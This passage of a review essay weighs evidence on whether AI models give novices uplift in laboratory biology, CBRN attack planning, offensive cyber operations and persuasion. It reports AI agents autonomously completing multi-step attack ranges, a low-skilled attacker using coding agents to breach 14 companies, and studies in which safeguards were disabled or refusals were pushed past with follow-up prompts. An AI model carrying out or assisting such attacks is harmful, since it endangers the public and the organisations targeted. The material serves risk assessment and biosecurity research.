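| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

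None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in cell culture (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models and 62.5% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Participants also chose whether to keep attending, so the groups that remained may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

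The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than any of them expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

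Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that with so few people finishing, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Those who finished were also probably unusual. Given the internet group's success rates on each of the three tasks, only about 1% would have completed all three if success on each task had been independent. The actual figure was 6.6%, so success was concentrated in a small number of people. The main outcome therefore depends largely on how much models help the most capable novices, and may not reflect how much they help an average one.

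Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than no benefit, and a threefold one is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

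People with models also got further in the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed the step. (Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

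Models may also have helped people work faster. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. This could matter to someone with a fixed amount of time or material, even if the eventual success rate were the same. The researchers found no significant difference in time for the other tasks in the core sequence.

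Hong and colleagues describe the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work as very small, short or both. In one of them, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices carry out a standard laboratory procedure in bacteria, some with a model and some without. The results favoured the model but were not statistically significant. With only ten people, an effect would have had to be enormous to reach significance, so the trial adds little to the larger one except a result in the same direction.

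### Why did strong written results not carry over?

Measured by odds ratios, models helped novices much more with written work than with laboratory work. The odds ratios for the five laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues range from about 0.8 for molecular cloning to about 1.8 for cell culture, compared with 4.16 for written tests and 4.7 for protocols. The intervals are wide enough that the true effect on some laboratory tasks could be much larger, but the pooled estimate makes this unlikely for the typical task.

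A difference in model strength cannot explain this, because the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used many of the same models. Safety classifiers cannot explain it either, because they were switched off in the laboratory trial.

A difference in how people used the models is a more plausible explanation. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using precise technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice in the lab may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or whether an answer is wrong. All participants had four hours of training in using models, but this may not have been enough. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments that models process). People who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule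 out a benefit.

This cannot be the whole explanation. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were also novices who used the models poorly, yet they gained a lot. Their questions came with the facts and often with a list of possible answers, so they could paste them into a model. About 80% of the participants asked for direct answers in this way. Participants in the laboratory had a goal and a room full of equipment, and had to work out for themselves what to ask.

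Laboratory work also gives people feedback that a written test does not. A novice whose cells die learns that something went wrong and can try again, with or without a model. Over eight weeks, this may have let the internet group catch up. The cell culture results fit this explanation, since models made people faster but most of the internet group still succeeded eventually. The harder tasks, where few people in either group succeeded, do not show this pattern.

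### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

The most common explanation for the small gain in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain from experience and find hard to write down or teach. A model can explain how to handle living cells, but a person still has to practise and learn what healthy cells look like. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better text from better models will not help them much, and inexperience will continue to protect against misuse.

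Some of the participants' reports support this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach manual technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

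The results for individual tasks fit the tacit knowledge explanation less well. Cell culture had the largest gain in percentage points, though it depends heavily on unwritten skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging the health of cells by eye. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, models should have helped least there. Molecular cloning, which includes a good deal of planning on a computer, was the only individual task in which the model group did worse.

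More than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture with no teacher. This agrees with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

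Jia and colleagues therefore accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but deny that basic laboratory skill is one. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills. But most of those people had teachers, working laboratories and experienced colleagues, which a person acting secretly might lack. And although many participants in the trial learned individual skills within eight weeks, only about 6% managed to combine them and complete the core sequence.

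A closer look at the cloning task provides a more direct test. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before cloning anything by hand, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. These choices require no manual skill, and a model with enough information should be able to help with them.

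In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded. On those figures, nearly four out of five people who chose correctly failed at the lab work, which would suggest that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several options at once, and only some of what they received was right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what people used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used an unsuitable combination of materials, and another four had chosen suitable materials but the wrong method. The other 29 reached the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at that step could therefore be as high as 41%, almost twice the 21% implied by the original count.

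| Stage of the cloning task (model group) | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Reached the hands-on step with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

The transcripts suggest that this was partly because the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and supplies. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Similarly, in AISI's own tests in 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed for this kind of design but struggled to complete it from start to finish.

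Under the revised count, tacit knowledge was the deciding obstacle for at most about a third of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed. Of the 48, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 had a workable plan and may have failed because they lacked manual skill, but bad luck, a lack of time or more bad advice at a later step could also explain it. Some of the 31 might also have failed in the lab if they had planned correctly.

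Better advice might have raised the model group's completion rate above the internet group's. If all 60 people had reached the bench with a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, so the model group would have led by 14 points instead of trailing slightly. This rough estimate is optimistic, because the 29 who chose well were probably more capable than the others and so more likely to succeed at the bench.

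The recount covers one of the three core tasks and excludes virus production, where only 18% of people with models succeeded. It also relies on what participants wrote in their notebooks. Because it counts only people with models, it cannot show whether the models led people to worse choices than they would have made alone or just failed to improve their choices. The second is more likely, because the two groups had similar success rates.

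Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that these models handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. Novices are especially likely to ask such questions, so both improvements should help them most. SecureBio is not neutral, since it helped to run Zhang and colleagues' study and argues publicly that inexperience is a weak defence. Better advice also does not guarantee more successful experiments, and only another laboratory trial could measure how much it improves novices' results. But the part of the barrier that came from models' mistakes will shrink as models improve, so it is not safe to assume from the mid-2025 results that novices with newer models would do as badly.

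## Does the help differ between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning?

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of people using models for dangerous tasks, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 people, mixed the CBRN domains together and found no significant uplift. In Gupta and colleagues' own study, which Amazon and the outside evaluator Nemesys Insights published in July 2026, people wrote plans in each of the four domains separately. They found clear uplift only in radiological planning and concluded that uplift depends on the domain. Their design is much better at measuring uplift within a domain than at comparing domains.

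### How the study worked

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. They checked the registrants by hand, turned away those who knew too much or too little, and assigned the rest to domains according to what they had studied. This produced 527 usable entries.

Each domain had three groups. One group wrote a plan in six hours without the model, and another did the same with it. The third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help in a second, four-hour session. Participants saw the model under a false name, so they could not tell which company had made it.

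Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. At least two technical experts judged the science in each plan, and at least two operational experts, who had studied or worked against terrorism and organised crime, judged the practical side. If their scores were far apart, another expert graded the plan. The experts scored each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, and also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

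Some of the published counts do not agree. The group sizes add up to 531 entries, not 527. The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the methods section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and counting the 11 who overlap only once would give 67. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the results much.

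### What counts as material uplift

The study measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from having a model while making a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues estimated it by comparing the plans written from scratch with the model to all those written without it. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using a model to improve an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing the third group's revised plans with the same people's first versions.

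Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its CBRN threshold at "material" uplift over public research and existing tools. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one score improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10) in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance test stricter when researchers examine many scores at once.

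This rule guards against false alarms, but it could miss uplift that matters. Someone planning an attack could use a model from the start and would not need it to be good at revising too. In at least one domain, the model improved results on one of these tasks and worsened them on the other, both by statistically significant amounts, so a domain can fail the rule even when the model helps with one of them.

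The 10% requirement also makes uplift hard to detect when success is rare. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of successful delivery. If the average without the model had been 1%, the model would have made success seven times as likely, but the gain of six percentage points would not have counted as material.

The rule is too lenient in one respect. The experts scored each stage separately, so a gain at any one stage can count as material even if that stage was never what stopped people from succeeding.

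A more basic flaw in the revisionist comparison is that the third group had four more hours to work on their plans, and no group revised a plan without the model. People often improve a draft when they return to it, so some or all of any gain could come from the extra time.

### Results in the four domains

Only radiological planning met the rule for material uplift. There, the model improved the scientific and technical side of plans that people wrote from scratch. To meet the rule, the result must also have included a revisionist gain, but Gupta and colleagues say much less about that.

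In the chemical domain, the model did not improve technical scores. Some operational scores rose by close to the threshold when people revised their plans, but only in the comparison that gave people extra time, so this is weak evidence that the model helped. Biological and nuclear planning showed no material uplift, and Gupta and colleagues describe biology as the domain of least concern.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
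|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from scratch without the model | 92 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Plans from scratch with the model | 45 | 49 | 35 | 46 |
| Plans revised with the model | 45 | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of successful delivery (technical experts) | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Chance of successful delivery (operational experts) | 23% | 25% | 25% | 14% |
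| Threshold for chance of delivery | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |

The row for expert-level instruction gives the share of rated cases in which experts judged the model's scientific help to be at least as good as an expert's. All four domains passed the study's 10% threshold. These percentages do not measure uplift, because they do not account for what people could have found without the model. The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This may be because the internet already gave people more of what they needed for chemical planning, so equally good instruction added less.

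The last three rows concern whether a plan would work in practice. Gupta and colleagues took the lower of the two expert averages and compared it with how often plotters in historical records had got that far. Radiological planning was the only domain to pass, partly because its threshold was low, based on three successes in 42 recorded plots, compared with 214 in 387 for chemical planning. Chemical planning would also have passed if the threshold had been 7% for every domain, but no domain would have passed at 26%.

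Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all these figures are experts' guesses, which varied a great deal. For biological plans, operational experts put the chance of delivery more than three times as high as technical experts did, although the two groups were judging different aspects of each plan. For radiological plans, both groups put the chance of mass casualties at 21% on average, but none of the 42 historical plots caused 100 casualties, the number participants were told to plan for. The estimates are more useful for comparing plans within a domain than as real probabilities.

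### Does this show that uplift depends on the domain?

Gupta and colleagues report no direct test of whether uplift differs between domains in their main results or appendices. They base their conclusion only on which domains passed. The study was also too small to detect anything but a large difference. For generative uplift, a rough calculation from the group sizes puts the standard error of the difference between the radiological and chemical gains at about 0.27 standard deviations. The two gains would have to differ by more than half a standard deviation to be significantly different, even without a correction for testing many scores. That is about as large as the average gain from AI that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their review of other tasks. A direct test might still have found a difference, but the published pass and fail results don't show whether there is one.

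The gap in expert-level instruction is much too large to be chance. If the percentages are based on about one rating per plan, the 50-point difference between chemistry and biology is nearly eight standard errors. But different technical experts rated the two domains, and the chemists may have been more generous than the biologists. This explanation is weaker for the gap between radiological and nuclear planning (68% and 26%), because mostly the same experts rated both.

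Nuclear participants also did not need a relevant college course, and they had ten times the budget. They had to plan how to obtain and move material, while participants in the other three domains had to plan an attack that would harm at least 100 people. The nuclear plans therefore involved more logistics and less science, and any difference in uplift could come from the kind of task as easily as from the domain.

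The chemical, biological and radiological tasks were more alike, with the same budget and similar goals, but their participants differed. Gupta and colleagues assigned people to domains by their existing knowledge, not at random, so chemistry students wrote the chemical plans and biology students wrote the biological ones. If one group already knew more about its task, a model would have had less to add. Assigning the same people differently might have changed the ranking.

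Safeguards could also explain part of the pattern. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same study in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They too report an uplift study with Nemesys Insights that found a meaningful gain only in the radiological domain, though they count nearly 800 participants, perhaps because they include people whose entries were not usable. They say the results for the other three domains confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems work, which would make sense only if those systems were active during the test.

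The study may have measured how readily the model helped in each domain, as well as its knowledge. On multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% in biology and 71% in chemistry, but experts were far more likely to rate its instruction as expert-level in chemistry than in biology. The biology and chemistry tests may not be equally hard, but this reversal would be expected if the model withheld more help in biology.

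An earlier Amazon model did refuse 17% of 120 biology prompts and partly avoid another 18%, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). The tests covered only biology, so they cannot show whether the model refused or avoided biology prompts more often than radiological ones. To separate a model's knowledge from its refusals, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the safeguards switched off, as Hong and colleagues did when they switched off the safety classifiers in their laboratory trial.

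The study tested only one model, so even a real difference between domains might not appear in models with other training data or safeguards. The study gives reasonable evidence that this model helped novices write better radiological plans, but only weak evidence that it helped more with radiological plans than with plans in the other domains.

### Mitigation and retest

Amazon responded to the radiological result before releasing the model more widely. It trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and updated the system that screens its content. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues also mention extra monitoring of related topics. Gupta and colleagues then retested the model by the same criteria and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

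They do not give figures for the retest, so it is hard to tell how much the changes achieved. They describe the original radiological uplift as only slightly above the threshold. If the model's true effect had been exactly at the threshold, at least half of repeat studies would have fallen below it by chance, even with no change to the model. A large fall in the radiological scores, with little change in the other domains, would be much better evidence that the mitigation worked.

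The retest also doesn't show whether the changes made the model less useful for harmless questions about radiation, which come up in medicine, industry and reactor safety. Finding out would require a separate test of legitimate work. The study does show that a developer can aim a restriction at one domain.

### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Few other studies have compared several CBRN domains using the same method. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts worked through scenarios in all four domains and tried to get more useful information from the model than was available on the web. They found minimal uplift in every domain. In biological, chemical and radiological planning, the model mostly saved time in gathering public information, because its answers lacked detail or got steps wrong. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable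 but contained little that was not already on the web.

The nuclear domain stood out in Google's tests, and the radiological domain stood out in Amazon's. If uplift depended mainly on the domain, the same one should stand out in both. However, the companies tested different models, and Google had experts question its model instead of measuring what novices could do with it.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's participants had only six hours to write a plan, so a model that saved them time could have improved their plans even if they would eventually have found the same information without it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have weeks or months. They told experts not to mark plans down for being brief, but this would not help a participant who ran out of time before finding a crucial step. Some of the radiological uplift could therefore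 be the kind of time saving that Google found, which would matter less to someone with no deadline.

An older trial, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), compared two of the domains more directly. Meta had teams of two spend six hours planning either a chemical or a biological attack, some with Llama 3 and some without. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. Experts found no significant uplift overall or in either domain. But two non-significant results do not show that the gains were equal, and Llama 3 is too old for its results to be strong evidence about current models.

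Other work does not allow a comparison across all four domains. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons but has no section on radiological or nuclear ones. If developers look for uplift mainly in biology, they could miss a gain like the one Amazon found.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, recommends that future studies measure separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Doing this in each CBRN domain would help show how much of any difference between domains comes from the subject and how much from the kind of task.

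## Is the help greater where the whole task can be done on a computer?

Producing a virus takes laboratory work, but a person can carry out a cyberattack entirely on a computer. If physical work is what limits uplift in biology, a model should help novices much more with cyberattacks, because it can assist with every step. The models of 2025 mostly did not, but that changed in 2026 with better agents, which are programs that let a model run commands and respond to the results itself.

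### A trial with the models of 2025

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, tried to complete three chains of attack tasks on practice systems. Half had models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI.

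In general, models did not significantly raise the share of people who completed a whole chain, at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model, so the results cannot show much about how far the models helped. The core sequence in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had the same limitation.

On the easiest chain, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This resembles the skill-levelling found in office work, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited. In a rough calculation, if all 157 people attempted this chain and novices and technical participants were equally numerous, each of the four groups would have about 39 people. The standard error of the 13-point difference between the two gains would then be between 7 and 16 points, depending on the success rates, so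 the difference would not be significant whatever those rates were. Technical participants may also have gained less because more of them could finish the chain unaided.

Models helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Selection could also produce this pattern. If models help weaker novices past the first questions, some people who would otherwise have given up will attempt the later ones, which would make the models look less useful at that stage than they were.

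Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model as without one, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant.

Half of the people with models had at least one request refused. Of these, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Refusals slowed people down and may have reduced uplift, but the published results do not show by how much.

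### Other evidence on people with AI help

A smaller study found a clearer gain by counting steps instead of completed attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied low-skill attackers, whom security specialists call script kiddies. 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

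When Che and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each task and combined the eight estimates, the result was no longer significant. A randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no effect. Together with RAND's trial, this suggests that novices using the models of 2025 got further into an attack but seldom completed a hard one.

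AI had a much larger advantage in a security competition on the Hack The Box training platform. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight attempted at least one of 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

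These figures do not measure uplift, because teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up an AI agent for a security competition probably know more about computers than the average entrant. The results are more useful for comparing areas within security, since the same teams competed in all nine. Even within computer security, the AI advantage was about three times as large in some areas as in others. It was greatest in secure coding and blockchain, and smallest in general coding and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions).

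### When the model does the work

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI could contribute to an attack. In the "uplift" scenario, the AI works with a person who still does much of the work, while in the "autonomy" scenario it is the main operator from start to finish. The autonomy scenario can also produce uplift as this report uses the term, because a person who starts an agent may achieve far more than they could with a search engine.

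A novice has to do less with an agent than with a chatbot. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the problem, understand the answer, type in the commands and report what happened. If the novice leaves out an important error message, the next answer may be useless. An agent reads the error message itself, changes its approach and tries again. The user still has to choose a goal, install the program, pay for it and perhaps restart it when it freezes, but this takes little knowledge of computer security.

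Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested AI agents on the challenges from RAND's trial. They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They put no meaningful security knowledge into their instructions and intervened only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the model fees totalled less than US$20. Human participants had been given eight hours, and almost none of them had solved the harder challenges.

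No novices took part in this second study, so it measured what the agents could do rather than uplift. Some novices might fail to install the program, give up after a refusal or not notice that the agent had stalled. In one case, a model also benefited from progress another model had already made on the same target. But neither point is likely to explain most of the change. If novices could get the same results from these agents, their uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody solved them in the original trial.

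The follow-up used newer models and also had them act instead of advise. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would have to give one group of novices the newer models as chatbots and another group the same models as agents. The combined effect matters more for judging risk, because anyone who uses a current agent gets both improvements.

The comparison also shows how quickly a trial of people using models can go out of date. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, three months before RAND published its finding of mostly insignificant uplift. When models only gave advice, novices couldn't make use of much of what the models could do, as Zhang and colleagues found in biology. With an agent, a novice can get most of that capability by asking for the result, so the model's own score becomes a much better guide to uplift.

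### Longer simulated attacks

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one that imitates a company's network of about 20 machines, where the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack.

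Until early 2026, models could not reliably finish attacks of this length. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed, *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors.

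In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives later results from a joint assessment that AISI and its American counterpart published in July. They compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

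| Model | Results published | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Whole attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Leading American closed models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts (strongest models) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise in completed attacks between April and July could be partly luck. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes the failed attempts too.

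A small improvement at each step can make an agent finish much more often. Suppose, to simplify, that an agent has the same chance *r* of getting through each of the 32 steps and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then *r*³². At 90% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time, compared with 27% at 96% per step and about 72% at 99%. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, but this compounding helps explain how models could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing within months.

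The results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. A run at the maximum of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

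Lyptus Research found a similar effect when it estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. A low score under a small token limit may therefore be due more to the limit than to the model's ability.

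### How real attacks differ

AISI's practice ranges have no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, one clumsy attempt might lead the defenders to cut off the attacker's access. This especially affects the gains from extra computing, because an agent that can keep trying in an exercise might be caught after its first few failures in a real attack.

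Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. If he is right, exercises without defenders leave out the part of an attack that models are worst at. The consulting firm Booz Allen says active countermeasures cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The firm sells such countermeasures, so its figure needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that results against passive systems may not carry over to defended ones.

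Exercises also contain weaknesses that their designers put there, and the agent can usually tell when it has succeeded. Unknown flaws in well-tested software are harder to confirm. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws that models flagged in Palo Alto Networks' products were false alarms, though the rate fell as the security company gave the models more information about its systems. In the code of the widely used program Curl, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms. An expert who can sort real flaws from false ones therefore still has an advantage over a novice with the same model.

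But many real systems are poorly defended, and attackers can choose the easy ones. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agent did most of the technical work. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies, which shows that agents can substantially help a person with little skill attack real targets.

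One case cannot show how often such attacks succeed, and this one was discovered because the attacker was careless. He asked the agent to edit a CV that contained his full name. The records do not show that he made money from the stolen data. An agent can make up for a lack of technical skill without giving its user the judgement to avoid being caught or to profit from an attack.

*What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (IT-Online, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. About 67% of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share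 of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The similar number of techniques suggests that AI has narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers, but there is no comparison with the same people working without AI. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and a change in what it detects could explain some of the rise in risk. Anthropic expects skill to matter differently in future, as attackers set themselves apart by the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack.

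A better test would include people or programs defending the network. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) partly did this by having agents attack and defend at the same time, scoring them both for breaking in and for keeping services running. Sperisen and colleagues recommend active defenders for future evaluations, but warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Models also help defenders, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found among firms with early access to Mythos. A rise in what attackers can do therefore does not translate directly into more successful attacks.

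### Persuasion

Persuasion is another task a model can do entirely on a computer. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results compare the AI with human experts, so they do not measure how much the AI helps a person. But if the AI holds the conversation itself, its user needs little skill at persuasion. A novice who used it this way could gain more than the gap between the AI and the experts, since most novices are less persuasive than a champion debater. The novice would still have to find people willing to talk to the AI, which may be the harder part.

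### A difference in kind or in timing?

Randomised trials with the models of 2025 gave similar results for computer attacks and laboratory biology. In each domain, one trial found mostly insignificant uplift on complete tasks, but also signs that people with models got further than people without them. The trials differed in too many ways to rule out a moderate difference between the domains. But they do show that being able to do the whole task on a computer was not enough to produce large uplift when a novice still had to carry out the model's advice.

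The gap between how much models help with cyberattacks and with laboratory work grew when agents could do every step of an attack exercise themselves. Nothing similar has yet happened in the laboratory trials, where a novice still has to handle the equipment, keep samples clean and wait days for cells to grow, however good the model is. This difference will last until machines can do the physical work as well.

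Some steps in biology can also be done on a computer, though. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gain on a coding task. In the cloning task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, most of the people who requested materials but did not succeed had made an unworkable choice at the planning stage. An agent could take over that kind of planning, as agents took over the attack exercises. For these steps, biology probably differs from computer attacks only in when agents take over.

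AISI's laboratory research suggests that the physical steps may not hold novices back as much as the trial by Hong and colleagues implies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, internal AISI studies found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were better than experts with doctorates at helping to troubleshoot experiments. Without a success rate for similar novices who had no model, the first finding does not show how much the model helped.

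A laboratory trial in which agents do all the planning would test this. If many more novices then completed the core sequence, bad planning would have been the main obstacle, and uplift in biology would be following the same path as uplift in computer attacks, but later. If most still failed, the physical work would be a lasting barrier, and uplift would stay lower in the laboratory than on a computer even as models improved.

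## Why does the help vary from task to task?

At least six things could make a model more useful for one task than for another. The model may be better at the task, or the internet may offer less help with it. The user may find it easier to ask for what they need, or to notice a wrong answer. The task may involve less physical work, or the model's safeguards may interfere less. Most studies vary several of these at once, so they can rule out simple explanations more easily than they can confirm one.

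### What the model can do and what the internet already offers

A model that can't do a task is unlikely to help a novice do it. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where models seemed to help most, but struggled to get useful help with molecular cloning, which required the models to analyse DNA sequences.

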